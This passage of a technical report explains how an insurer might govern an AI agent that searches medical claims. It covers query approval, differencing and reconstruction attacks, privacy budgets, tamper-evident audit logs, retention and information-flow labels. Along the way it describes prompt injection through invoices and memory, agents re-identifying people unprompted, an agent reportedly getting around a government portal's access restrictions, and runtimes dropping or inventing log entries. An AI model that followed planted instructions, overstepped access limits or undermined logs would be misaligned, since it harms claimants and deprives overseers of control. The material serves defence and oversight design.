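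The total is 5.5 hours of staff time a day. If people had to check all 990 person-linked queries, those alone would take 33 hours, and the approvers would be under pressure to skim.

The fixed rule differs from the FBI's batch justifications because it tests each claimant separately. If a planted instruction leads the agent to request a neighbour's invoice, the rule sends the request to a person if the neighbour has no matching bills, but lets it through if the neighbour has two. A mistake in the rule could also affect 900 queries a day, so the independent committee that approved the agent should approve the rule too, and a person should review a sample of the invoices it releases.

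The workload depends heavily on how many queries meet the rule. If half of the 990 did, a person would need 16.5 hours to check all 495. The insurer would then need more approvers or a narrower inquiry. Cutting each check to 30 seconds would bring the work back to about four hours, but approvers would have little time to find a reason to refuse.

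## Limiting what many queries reveal together

Suppose an investigator asks the insurer's agent for the total paid to the 12 patients who had knee treatment at a small clinic, and the answer is €61,400. The investigator then asks for the same total without the one patient who lives in a particular village, and the answer is €53,900. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that this patient received €7,500. Statisticians call this differencing. Each total covers more than ten people, so both questions could pass as routine queries that need no reason or approval. Checking each query separately can't catch the problem, because neither answer alone reveals the patient's payment.

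An agent can do something similar by narrowing a search. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforcement point that removes or masks protected data before the model receives them. Agents that had only written rules leaked protected data or completed a forbidden action in 57.6% of trials, and adding the enforcement point cut this to 0.2%. But in one trial an agent filtered on a masked email field and reported two matching rows for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". The database had applied the filter to the real addresses, so the counts revealed part of what the mask hid. The insurer should stop its agent from filtering on fields that it may not read.

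### Group sizes, overlaps and query auditing

A database with a minimum group size doesn't return totals that cover fewer than, say, ten people. This blocks a direct question about one patient, but both groups in the example are large enough to pass. Raising the minimum to 100 doesn't help at a larger clinic, where the investigator can ask about all 400 patients and then about 399 of them. A series of queries that isolates someone this way is called a tracker. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) reports that trackers take few resources to build.

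The database could also refuse a query whose group overlaps too much with an earlier one. That would block the queries on the groups of 12 and 11, but three totals can reveal a payment even when the groups overlap less. If Anna and Ben together received €10,500, Ben and Carla €7,000, and Anna and Carla €11,500, then adding the two totals that include Anna, subtracting the third and halving the result gives her payment of €7,500. The same arithmetic works if large groups replace Ben and Carla. A strict overlap rule would also block ordinary work, since a total by region and a total by treatment cover many of the same people.

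Query auditing is more thorough. The software records the queries it has answered and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with the earlier answers, would reveal a person's value. But checking a long history takes a lot of computing, and people can get around the limits by pooling their answers.

A refusal can also reveal information. Suppose the agent learns that the highest payment among Anna, Ben and Carla was €7,500, then asks for the highest among Ben and Carla. If that is also €7,500, the software can answer safely. If it is lower, the answer would show that Anna received the €7,500, so the software refuses, but the agent can infer the same thing from the refusal. To prevent this, the software can decide whether to refuse using only the questions and earlier answers. The agent could then predict every refusal, so it would learn nothing from one. But the software would have to refuse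 whenever any possible answer would be revealing, even if the true answer is harmless.

### Reconstructing records from approximate answers

Adding a small random error to each answer blurs the difference between two totals, but in 2003 the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim proved that small errors are not enough if someone can ask many questions. In their attack, each query counts the people who fit some description and have a secret trait, such as a psychiatric diagnosis. The attacker already knows everything about these people except the trait.

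*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains two versions of the attack. In the first, every count may be wrong by up to 5% of the number of people in the database. An attacker who asks about every possible group can still recover the trait for at least 80% of them, but this takes 2ⁿ queries for n people, which is impractical for all but tiny databases. In the second, the errors must be well below the square root of n, but the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to n.

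For a clinic with 400 patients, the square root of the number of patients is 20. An agent that could get counts accurate to within two or three might need several hundred queries to estimate the patients' diagnoses. At one query every 17 seconds, it would make 400 in under two hours. Each answer rules out any set of diagnoses that would have produced a noticeably different count. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds values that fit all the answers.

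The attack has worked on Diffix, a commercial product that adds noise to its answers and suppresses low counts. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes the attack and follow-up simulations in which a personal laptop solved each linear program in under four seconds. Larger errors in the answers can stop this kind of reconstruction without protecting everyone. Cohen and colleagues point out that a database that answers from a random half of its records prevents an attacker from recovering most of the secrets, but can still expose everything about the people in that half.

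### Differential privacy and its budget

Differential privacy adds enough random error that no one person's records have much effect on an answer. Take two copies of the archive, D and D′, that differ only in one claimant's records. A method of answering is differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

P(the answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(the answer from D′ is in S).

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, including the claimant's records makes any answer at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

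A common method adds random noise to each answer. The typical size of the noise is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One claimant changes a count of people by at most 1, so at ε = 0.1 the count is typically off by about 10. If the insurer caps each claimant's contribution to a total at €10,000, the typical error at the same ε is €100,000. That hides the €7,500 payment but makes the total for 12 patients useless. On a regional total of €20 million, the same error is only 0.5%.

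Every query adds to the privacy loss. *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines the privacy budget as the largest loss a database may incur in answering queries. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this budget to money: giving more to one part of a system makes that part more accurate but leaves less for the rest.

Simple composition adds the losses, so 5,000 queries at 0.1 each come to 500. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2018) sets out an improved rule by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, known as advanced composition. It gives a lower total in return for a small allowance, δ (delta), which is roughly the chance that the guarantee fails. In its standard form, the total for k queries is

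kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

With δ at one in a million, the insurer's 5,000 queries have a total privacy loss of 52.6 + 37.2, or about 90. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves a tighter bound, but it doesn't lower the total enough to help. At a total loss of 1, one person's records can make an outcome up to 2.7 times as likely. At 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at 90 it is about 10³⁹, so the guarantee is meaningless.

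With a budget of 1 and simple composition, the agent could ask ten of these queries and would use up the budget in under three minutes. The insurer could instead add more noise and spread the budget over all 5,000 queries. Under advanced composition, each query could then use about 0.0026, and each count would typically be off by nearly 400. Those 5,000 queries cover only one day, and resetting the budget each morning wouldn't restore the protection, because yesterday's claimants are still in the archive and the agent keeps learning about them.

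Some agents and query systems are designed to stop when their privacy budget runs low. An example in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) allows up to 32 private calls at 0.025 each, or 0.8 in total, and counts every retry. *LAPRAS* (2026) reserves part of its budget for queries it predicts, and halts if the reserve falls too low. An agent that makes 5,000 queries a day would be halted for most of the day.

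The insurer could instead use its privacy budget once to produce a noisy table of bills by month, region and treatment. The agent could then query this table as often as it liked without further privacy loss. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a similar approach that generates synthetic documents for an agent to search. Both the table and the synthetic documents will lack some details that an investigator later wants, and updating either with new claims uses more of the budget. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help companies assess a vendor's privacy promises.

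### Tasks that need individual records

Differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of one person's records, so it can't protect a task that depends on reading those records.

| Task at the insurer | What the agent needs | Does differential privacy suit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the cost of physiotherapy by region | Totals over thousands of claimants | Yes |
| Finding clinics with unusually many suspicious pairs of bills | A count for each clinic | Partly, because 300 pairs would stand out through the noise but 15 might not |
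| Deciding whether two bills cover one session | Both invoices | No |
| Answering a claimant's complaint | That claimant's file | No |

The insurer could use noisy counts to choose which clinics to investigate, then give the agent individual records only for those clinics.

Removing names from records helps less than it used to, because agents can work out whose records they are. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents the film ratings of 1,000 anonymous Netflix users and a fragment of one user's history. When the fragment contained only two ratings, with errors added to their dates and scores, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time. A matching method that specialists designed in 2008 succeeded 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% at a more lenient setting. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method, at 53.3%.

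Agents also identify people when nobody asks them to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables with one person in common and an ordinary task, such as checking whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. Each table had only ten records and there was always a match, so the rates would probably differ in an archive of 2,000,000 claimants.

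An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's average rate on the ordinary tasks from 77% to 7%, while its task score fell from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked Claude to find a specified person, the same instruction cut the rate from 98% to 3%, but the task score fell to 0.45, and Claude began to refuse legitimate comparisons too.

An agent can sometimes guess protected information from a single record. In four of 1,065 trials with full protection, the agents that Millstone and colleagues tested gave an email address that the enforcement point had withheld from them. They had worked it out from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format.

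Web access gives an agent many more clues. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested agents that compile profiles of people from public pages. The agents found about 96 to 101 correct facts, compared with 15.4 for human experts, and one run took about five minutes. An agent that searches medical claims should therefore not be able to search the web in the same case, because the insurer can't limit what outside information the agent combines with the claims.

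### Counting people instead of queries

A rate limit restricts how many queries an agent can make in a minute or a day. It slows down an intruder or a runaway agent and gives staff time to notice, but it doesn't limit how much each query returns. A separate cap can limit the number of records in each response, though the agent can still ask for the next batch.

The insurer can also limit how many different people's records the agent receives over a whole case. The enforcement point keeps a list of the claimants whose records it has released, even if the records had no names on them. Each claimant counts once, however many of their invoices the agent receives. If a script finds suspicious pairs of bills for 3,000 of the 40,000 claimants, the committee that approves the agent could set the limit at 3,300. When the agent reaches the limit, it stops, and the investigator has to explain why the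 case needs more people's records.

This limit would stop a planted instruction from collecting the whole region's invoices, but an intruder could still take 3,300 people's records. It also wouldn't stop an employee from looking up a former partner, because that adds only one person to the total. So the insurer still needs to require reasons for queries linked to a person.

Counting people also doesn't measure how much the agent has learned about each one. A list of someone's appointments, pharmacies and travel claims can reveal a great deal about their life, much as the European Court of Human Rights said of communications data collected in bulk. The insurer therefore needs a second limit, on how many records and kinds of data the agent can combine about one claimant. To apply either limit, the enforcement point has to recognise the same person under different identifiers, because otherwise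 it may count one claimant as several people.

The enforcement point must also update the total before it releases each result. If ten places remain under the limit and the agent sends 100 requests at once, all 100 could pass a check against the old total. Millstone and colleagues' design requires these checks to run one at a time, but their released system doesn't include cumulative limits and they did not test any.

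### Totals across sessions, users and agents

If the allowance resets with every session, an investigator can get round the limit by opening a new session. Two investigators can also split the work, with one asking about the 12 patients and the other about the 11. The insurer therefore needs a shared ledger outside the agents, with totals for each case, each investigator and each claimant. If an agent passes part of its task to other agents, their queries should count towards its allowance. Otherwise, ten agents could retrieve data on ten times as many people.

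When users share an allowance, one of them can exhaust it and block everyone else. *Big Bird* (2025), a design for privacy budgets that many websites share, proves a bound on how much an attacker can distort another party's results this way. The insurer could give each team a smaller allowance within the overall one.

A ledger is still a poor tool for recognising which facts become sensitive in combination. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies this problem using agents that each hold one table that is harmless on its own. In one example, the first table links customer numbers to names, the second links them to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he may be worried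 about his heart.

Across 119 scenarios, attackers obtained the sensitive fact over 60% of the time when the agents only reasoned about each request before answering. The attackers received a correct plan, so those who must find their own might succeed less often. When each agent also tried to infer what the attacker already knew, the agents blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive requests, but legitimate tasks succeeded only 53% to 62% of the time.

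Patil and colleagues got a better balance by letting the agents share their query histories and giving each one a veto. These agents blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive requests, and 66% to 70% of legitimate tasks succeeded. Because they still let through at least one sensitive request in ten, the insurer should add such vetoes to the ledger's fixed limits and not let the agents vote to exceed those limits.

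## Logging what the agent asked, read and did

The ledger used to enforce the limits on a case holds only totals. It can show that the insurer's agent has received the records of 2,900 claimants, but not which invoices the agent opened, when, or why. To find that out, a reviewer needs a log with an entry for every query, including those the enforcement point refused.

### What one record contains

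A July 2026 draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, says a log of an agent's actions must record at least the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or data it accessed, the action it requested, whether the system allowed it, the time, and an identifier that links related events. A newer draft replaced this one in September, but Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that its minimum fields still leave out the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. At the insurer, a log with only those fields would look the same whether the agent opened a suspicious clinic's invoice or a neighbour's.

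The table shows a fuller record for one query in the physiotherapy inquiry. Several components contribute to the record, so no single component can misreport the whole event.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Case 417, duplicate physiotherapy billing in the northern region, query 212 | Authorisation server |
| Person responsible | Investigator 0382 | Authorisation server |
| Agent and model version | Claims agent 3.2, with the model version of 14 September 2026 | Runtime |
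| Credential | Token number 7719, valid for last year's northern physiotherapy claims and invoices until 17:00 | Authorisation server |
| Exact query | Open invoices 88104 and 88391 | Enforcement point |
| Reason | Bills 51207 and 51466 are for the same claimant, treatment and day | Enforcement point, from the billing table |
| Approval | Allowed at 10:14:07 under version 4 of the fixed rule, with no human approval needed | Enforcement point |
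| Records returned | Two invoices for claimant 1204518, with a hash of each | Document archive |
| Records placed in the model's context | Both invoices, with the diagnosis hidden | Gateway between the runtime and the model |
| Later actions | Clinic 118 added to the fraud team's list at 10:16 | Enforcement point |

A hash is a short string that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The credential field holds the token's number, not the token itself, because anyone who found a working token in the log could use it.

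The log needs the version numbers of the model and the rules because the insurer will update both, and version 5 of a rule might block a query that version 4 allowed. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) recommends recording the policy version, the inputs to the decision and any human approval.

The records a query returns can differ from those placed in the model's context. The runtime may truncate a long result or add text that no query returned, such as a lesson from the agent's memory. If a planted instruction misleads the agent, the log's context field shows which documents the model had just received.

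Each later action gets its own entry with the same case and query numbers. Existing entries never change, so the viewer has to assemble the full record when somebody opens it.

Some commercial products already log much of this. According to Microsoft, audit records for its Copilot assistants list the files accessed, their sensitivity labels, the agent and model versions, and any policy that blocked access. The records can also include the detection of a planted instruction in a file.

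### Why the runtime should not keep the only log

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the runtime wrote the record. Such records can lose events without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one message, the runtime rejected the message and recorded neither it nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

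Dai and colleagues then kept a second record outside the runtime and compared it with the runtime's own record. The comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. In a similar test, a model that read only the runtime's record detected about half of the alterations. These tests used coding tasks, so the rates may differ for database searches.

The insurer should therefore make its main record where the data leave the archive. The enforcement point records each request before releasing any data, and the database records what it returned. If the log's storage fails, the enforcement point refuses all requests, which stops the agent's work but prevents unlogged searches. A query that appears in the database's log but not in the enforcement point's log means that somebody reached the archive by another route. But the log will omit any search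 that its designers did not count as a query, as happened with the FBI's filter tool.

The agent's own account of its reasoning is still worth keeping as a supplement. In Dai and colleagues' main test, three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the runtime's full record, including the agent's explanations, but in 17% or less when given only the final code.

A planted instruction can shape the agent's explanation, and the runtime can misquote that explanation. Dai and colleagues had a runtime insert a sentence that the agent's model never wrote. In all 14 cases, a model asked to describe the run quoted that sentence as the agent's report.

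### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's files and mail, had a serious logging gap until August 2025. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally showed that Copilot had opened it, but not if the user also asked Copilot not to link to the file. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by the security company Pistachio, describes how its employee Zack Korman found the gap on 4 July.

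Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a gap in the contents of Copilot's audit events for files stored in SharePoint Online. The gap depended on whether the answer included a link, so the log was probably recording what Copilot cited instead of what it opened. An employee could have used this to read a client list unnoticed before joining a competitor. The gap could also occur by accident, and Korman came across it while testing a product that relied on the log.

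Microsoft told Korman it would release a full fix on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, and said it had no plans to tell customers. Customers who used Copilot before the fix may therefore have incomplete logs without knowing it. Pistachio says that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

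Configuration mistakes can still create gaps in the logs. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from a company's monitoring if the company's subscription to one audit feed lapses. The insurer can look for such failures by running a test query every day and checking that it appears in each log.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

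*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey's sponsor appears to be Illumio, a security company whose vice-president of industry strategy interprets the results in the article.

Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* reported a similar figure in 2025, with 52% of companies saying they could track and audit all the data that agents used or shared. That figure appears to come from a survey of 353 IT professionals by SailPoint, which sells software for managing access. TechRadar's *Love and hate* names SailPoint as the survey's sponsor. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reported another survey,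 which found that 46% of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the past 30 days.

Illumio and SailPoint both sell security products, so they benefit from alarming results. But the true share of organisations with complete logs may be even lower, because these figures are based on what respondents believe. In July 2025, for example, a Copilot customer could have answered "yes" without knowing that its logs were incomplete.

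### Linking sub-agents to the original task

An agent may hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. If each one logs only its own name, a reviewer may see ten unrelated searches where one investigator asked one question. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose attaching a shared trace identifier and references to earlier events to every request. This could work as follows at the insurer:

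1. When the investigator opens case 417, the authorisation server creates a trace number and puts it in the main agent's token.
2. The main agent asks a sub-agent to read some invoices. The server issues the sub-agent its own, narrower token with the same trace number and the number of the request that created it.
3. The sub-agent passes a scanned invoice to another agent that reads handwriting, and the server repeats the process.
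4. The enforcement point refuses any token without a trace number and copies the numbers from valid tokens into the log.

A reviewer can then start from any invoice and follow the request numbers back to investigator 0382. The server signs each token, so an agent cannot change the numbers without making the token invalid.

Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent sends an email without a correlation identifier and a storage migration destroys the approval log for that hour. Nobody can then tell whether a person approved the email, so the correct finding is "undecidable" instead of "violation".

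Kühlewind and Birkholz also keep the audit store separate from the agent. Their design is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted.

### Making changes to the log visible

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents, software computes each entry's hash from its number, its content and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

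| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent groups northern claims by claimant, date and treatment | 0000 | 3a7f |
| 2 | The agent opens the invoice of investigator 0382's former partner | 3a7f | b21c |
| 3 | The agent adds clinic 118 to the list | b21c | 94ce |

Suppose the investigator persuades an administrator to replace the former partner's name in entry 2:

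1. The checking software recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 6d05, which does not match the stored b21c.
2. The administrator changes the stored hash to 6d05, but entry 3 still gives b21c as the previous hash.
3. The administrator corrects entry 3 as well, which changes its own hash from 94ce to e830.
4. The chain is now consistent again, but an outside party that saved 94ce can see that somebody rewrote the log.

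The outside copy is essential because an administrator who controls the log could recompute a whole day's hashes almost instantly. It also exposes deletion of the last few entries, which the chain alone would miss because the remaining links are unbroken. If the insurer sends out the latest hash every hour, an administrator can still rewrite about 200 entries before the next one is sent. Sending it every minute reduces this to three or four.

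The insurer could send the hashes to its external auditor, who would learn nothing about claimants from them. *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that nobody can overwrite, or a public transparency log. But a hash cannot restore a deleted entry, so the insurer also needs an encrypted copy of the full log that its own administrators cannot delete. Another proposal submitted to the IETF would have an independent party hold the records, because operators can change logs they control.

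A Merkle tree makes it easier to check a single entry. With four entries, the software hashes each one, then combines the hashes in pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. It combines the two results into one hash, called the root, which the outside party saves.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the insurer supplies that entry, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The checker computes the root from these and compares it with the saved copy. If the log has one entry for each of the year's 1,825,000 queries, the proof needs only 21 hashes. The proof reveals no other entries, so a claimant could check that an entry about their own invoice is in the log without seeing entries about anyone else's.

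### What an intact log cannot prove

A hash chain with an outside copy can show that nobody changed the entries after the copy was made, but not that the entries were true when they were written. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a runtime and then made the runtime omit or invent text in 28 runs. The chain passed its check in every run. Zhao reports that a log kept outside the runtime flagged all 28.

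Unlogged events are the harder problem. Zhao proves that a log cannot support a claim such as "every email had approval" if an unapproved email could have been sent without changing the independent records. Finding one email with no logged approval is enough to disprove the claim, provided that the approval log is complete.

If an insurer claims that its agent opened no psychiatric notes last year, a single entry in the archive's own log showing the agent opening one would disprove the claim. To support the claim, the insurer would have to show that every route to the notes creates a log entry, including routes through backups and administrators' accounts.

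Zhao's proofs also assume that the second record comes from a team outside the audited party's control. That assumption may hold if the insurer is investigating an employee, but it fails if management misuses the archive. Management controls the database, the enforcement point and the authorisation server, and it could connect another agent to a copy of the archive without logging anything.

The model's vendor may have an independent record of such an agent's activity. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the vendor's stored copy of every call matched the outside record exactly. But relying on the vendor's record would mean letting the vendor store claimants' medical details.

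### How much the log should copy

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a high-value target because it can contain the task, the agent's reasoning, the personal data the agent retrieved and details from its tokens. The insurer's log would also reveal which clinics and claimants the fraud team suspects.

Opening a log can leak data. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how a planted instruction could make a model write an image link containing a customer's details. When a developer opened the log entry, OpenAI's log viewer would send those details to the attacker. OpenAI was working on a fix in January 2026. The insurer's viewer should display only plain text and have no internet access.

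The insurer can reduce the risk by logging record numbers and hashes instead of the records. The estimates below assume 2 kilobytes for the fields of each query, 20 kilobytes for the records it returns, and ten queries per question. Zhao's sample entries are much smaller, at about 300 characters, but they contain no SQL or written reason.

| What the log stores | Average per query | Per year |
|---|---|---|
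| Fields, record numbers and hashes | 2 KB | 3.7 GB |
| The fields and a copy of each returned record | 22 KB | 40 GB |
| The fields and all the records in the model's context at each step | 112 KB | 204 GB |

Even the largest log would fit on a laptop, so storage costs should not determine which log to keep. But the largest log duplicates medical data. If the agent reads an invoice at the start of a question that takes ten queries, the log will contain ten copies of the invoice.

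The log can identify what the agent read by record number alone, as long as the archive keeps the version that the agent read. The log still needs its own encrypted copy of text that exists nowhere else, such as the investigator's question and the agent's answer.

### Access, retention and the law

Investigators and their agents should not be able to read the log, since they could learn about colleagues' cases from it. Administrators can maintain the storage without holding the decryption keys. A reviewer should see only one case at a time, and each reading should itself be logged. The insurer should use the log only to check searches, not to look for more fraud.

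The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. These logs must include the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

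The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise. Providers have a similar duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Microsoft keeps its audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days, slightly less than six months.

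In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

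The insurer's agent may fall outside these duties. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that the high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not managing health insurance claims. But an agent that flags possible fraud in applications for public sickness benefits is high-risk. The insurer's agent could become high-risk too if management used it to predict customers' medical costs and set their premiums.

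The GDPR applies to the insurer's log because the log contains personal data about claimants and staff. It requires a company to collect only the personal data it needs and to keep that data no longer than necessary, but it sets no fixed retention period. The insurer therefore has to justify both what it logs and how long it keeps each part.

Keeping the log for only a very short time would defeat its purpose. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later, so log entries kept for 30 days would already have been deleted.

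The insurer could keep claimants' details, queries and the agent's reasoning for six months after a case closes, and the times, decisions and rule versions for three years. *aiAuthZ* shows how to erase the six-month data without breaking the log's hash chain. Each entry's hash is computed from a digest (a hash of the content), so the encrypted content can be erased as long as the digest stays. The log records the erasure as a new entry.

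The digest of a short field can still identify someone, because anyone could hash all 2,000,000 claimant numbers and look for a match. The insurer can prevent this by adding a random value to each field before hashing it, and erasing that value when it erases the field.

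## Controlling what is kept, remembered and sent out

An agent copies records as it works, so the insurer can erase claimants' details from its log on schedule and still hold them in several other places. These copies belong to the last of the four stages that the European Court of Human Rights identified, in which a service stores its results, uses them and may pass them on.

### How long GCHQ kept what it collected

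The UK government described three retention periods to the court (paragraph 403). If GCHQ checked a communication only against strong selectors and found no match, it discarded the communication at once. It kept traffic for complex queries for a few days, then automatically deleted everything the queries had not selected for examination. It normally kept selected communications for no more than a few months, although staff could argue for keeping them longer in exceptional cases. An intelligence report that cited a communication remained after the communication was deleted.

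The published code of practice allowed GCHQ much longer, normally up to two years (paragraph 402). The court accepted these rules but said the shorter periods should ideally have appeared in legislation or other general measures (paragraph 405). The insurer should likewise write the periods it actually uses into the agent's authorisation.

An invoice that the agent opens and finds genuine is like traffic that matched nothing. If 2,600 of the 3,000 claimants with suspicious pairs of bills turn out to have had two real sessions, the agent's copies of their invoices should be deleted as soon as the check ends. Unresolved pairs could stay in its working files for three days and confirmed duplicates for three months. The original invoices stay in the archive, so deleting the copies gives less protection than GCHQ's deletions did. It mainly stops claimants' records from building up in places with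 weaker access rules.

### The copies an agent makes

The UK rules covered every copy, extract and summary as well as the original material (paragraphs 390 and 404). An agent makes more kinds of copy than an analyst does. The periods below are suggestions for the insurer, not legal limits.

| Copy | Suggested period | How to check the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the agent answers the question | Search the runtime's memory and disks for a test record |
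| Caches and temporary files, which save results for reuse | Three days | Repeat that search on the fourth day |
| Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a semantic search compares | As long as the source document | Compare the search index with the archive's list of documents every night |
| Saved memory | 90 days, unless a person renews the entry | Check each entry's sources against the list of deleted records |
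| Notebooks, files that hold the code of an analysis and its output | Three days for output, 90 days for code | Open a sample and look for leftover rows |
| Reports | Until any dispute with the clinic ends | List the files that have passed their deletion date |
| Data sent to the model's provider | Until the provider returns the reply | Rely on the contract and an outside auditor |
| Data sent to another agent | Until that agent returns its result | Require a deletion notice and inspect a sample |

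Lahjouji and Colaco point out that text can be recovered from embeddings, so an index of the insurer's letters is effectively another copy of the letters. This copy is easy to overlook because embeddings look like meaningless numbers.

The test record can be an invoice for an invented claimant with an unusual name. The insurer has the agent process the invoice, deletes it, and searches every system for the name once the retention periods have ended. A match proves that a deletion failed. Finding no match is weaker evidence that deletion worked, because a copy may survive in a backup or in a system nobody thought to search. The insurer can reduce that risk by encrypting each case's working files with a separate key and destroying the key on the deletion date, which makes any remaining copies unreadable.

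The provider's copy is the hardest to control, because the provider may receive the same invoice again at every step, on servers the insurer can't search. The insurer could avoid this copy by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but that model might be less capable.

### What the agent may remember

If investigators share an agent's saved memory, it should hold lessons about the data but no details about claimants. For example, the agent could save "The treatment codes changed format in May" but not "Claimant 1204518 has two sessions a day because of a spinal injury", which is medical information about a specific person.

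Ordinary software should reject any lesson that contains a name, a claimant number or a passage copied from a document. It will miss some paraphrases, so a person should also approve each lesson before other investigators' agents can use it.

Memory can also carry a planted instruction from one case into the next. If text planted in an invoice from clinic 118 leads the agent to save the lesson that this clinic's double bills are always genuine, the agent may pass over the clinic in later searches with no further planted text. Each lesson should therefore list its source documents, and the agent should trust the lesson no more than it trusts those documents.

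### Passing records to vendors and other agents

The European Court of Human Rights first gave specific guidance on sharing intercepted material in 2021, in paragraph 362 of its judgment. It did so because some states now share such material regularly, or even let foreign partners into their own systems. The table restates the Court's requirements, and the UK rules it approved, as conditions for a vendor or a partner's agent.

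| Rule in the judgment | Condition for the recipient |
|---|---|
| Domestic law must set out when a transfer may take place (362) | The authorisation names each recipient, the data it may receive and the purpose |
| The recipient must store the material securely and restrict onward disclosure (362, 395) | The vendor encrypts the data, does not train models on them, and passes them to no subcontractor or agent without consent |
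| Staff could disclose only as much as the recipient needed to know (393) | An agent that reads handwriting gets the unclear line of an invoice, without the claimant's name |
| A foreign recipient had to return or destroy the material once it no longer needed it (396) | The recipient deletes the data when the task ends and confirms this |
| Confidential material, such as a journalist's, needs stronger safeguards (362, 397) | Records in the protected tier leave only with a senior person's approval |
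| Transfers to foreign partners should be subject to independent control (362) | The committee that approved the agent also approves the list of recipients and inspects a sample of transfers |

The court held that a foreign partner need not offer protection comparable to the sender's or give an assurance before every transfer. One contract can therefore cover thousands of small requests from an agent. But the insurer can't rely on the looser standard of protection when it sends data outside the EU, because the GDPR forbids transfers that undermine the protection it guarantees.

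Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could view some of GCHQ's material on their own systems. Their analysts first had to complete the same legal training as GCHQ's staff (paragraphs 396 and 411). Likewise, if the insurer lets a partner's agent query the archive directly, that agent should go through the same enforcement point and be subject to the same tiers and limits as the insurer's own.

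### Following data with labels

An insurer can forbid a vendor by contract to pass on a diagnosis, but it also has to notice when its own agent is about to send one. After reading 40 invoices, the agent may include details from any of them in its next email. Information-flow control labels each piece of data, applies the label to anything the agent derives from that data, and blocks actions that the label forbids. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend it to builders who can adopt only one advanced safeguard. It is the only mechanism in their survey that addresses both facts that become sensitive when combined and facts that someone can infer over a whole session.

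Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out a version for agents with two labels. The integrity label shows whether the data come from a trusted source. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and combined data keep only the readers that all the inputs share:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

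Before each tool call, software outside the model checks two policies. An action with consequences, such as sending an email, must be based on trusted data, and everyone who will receive the data must be on the list of permitted readers.

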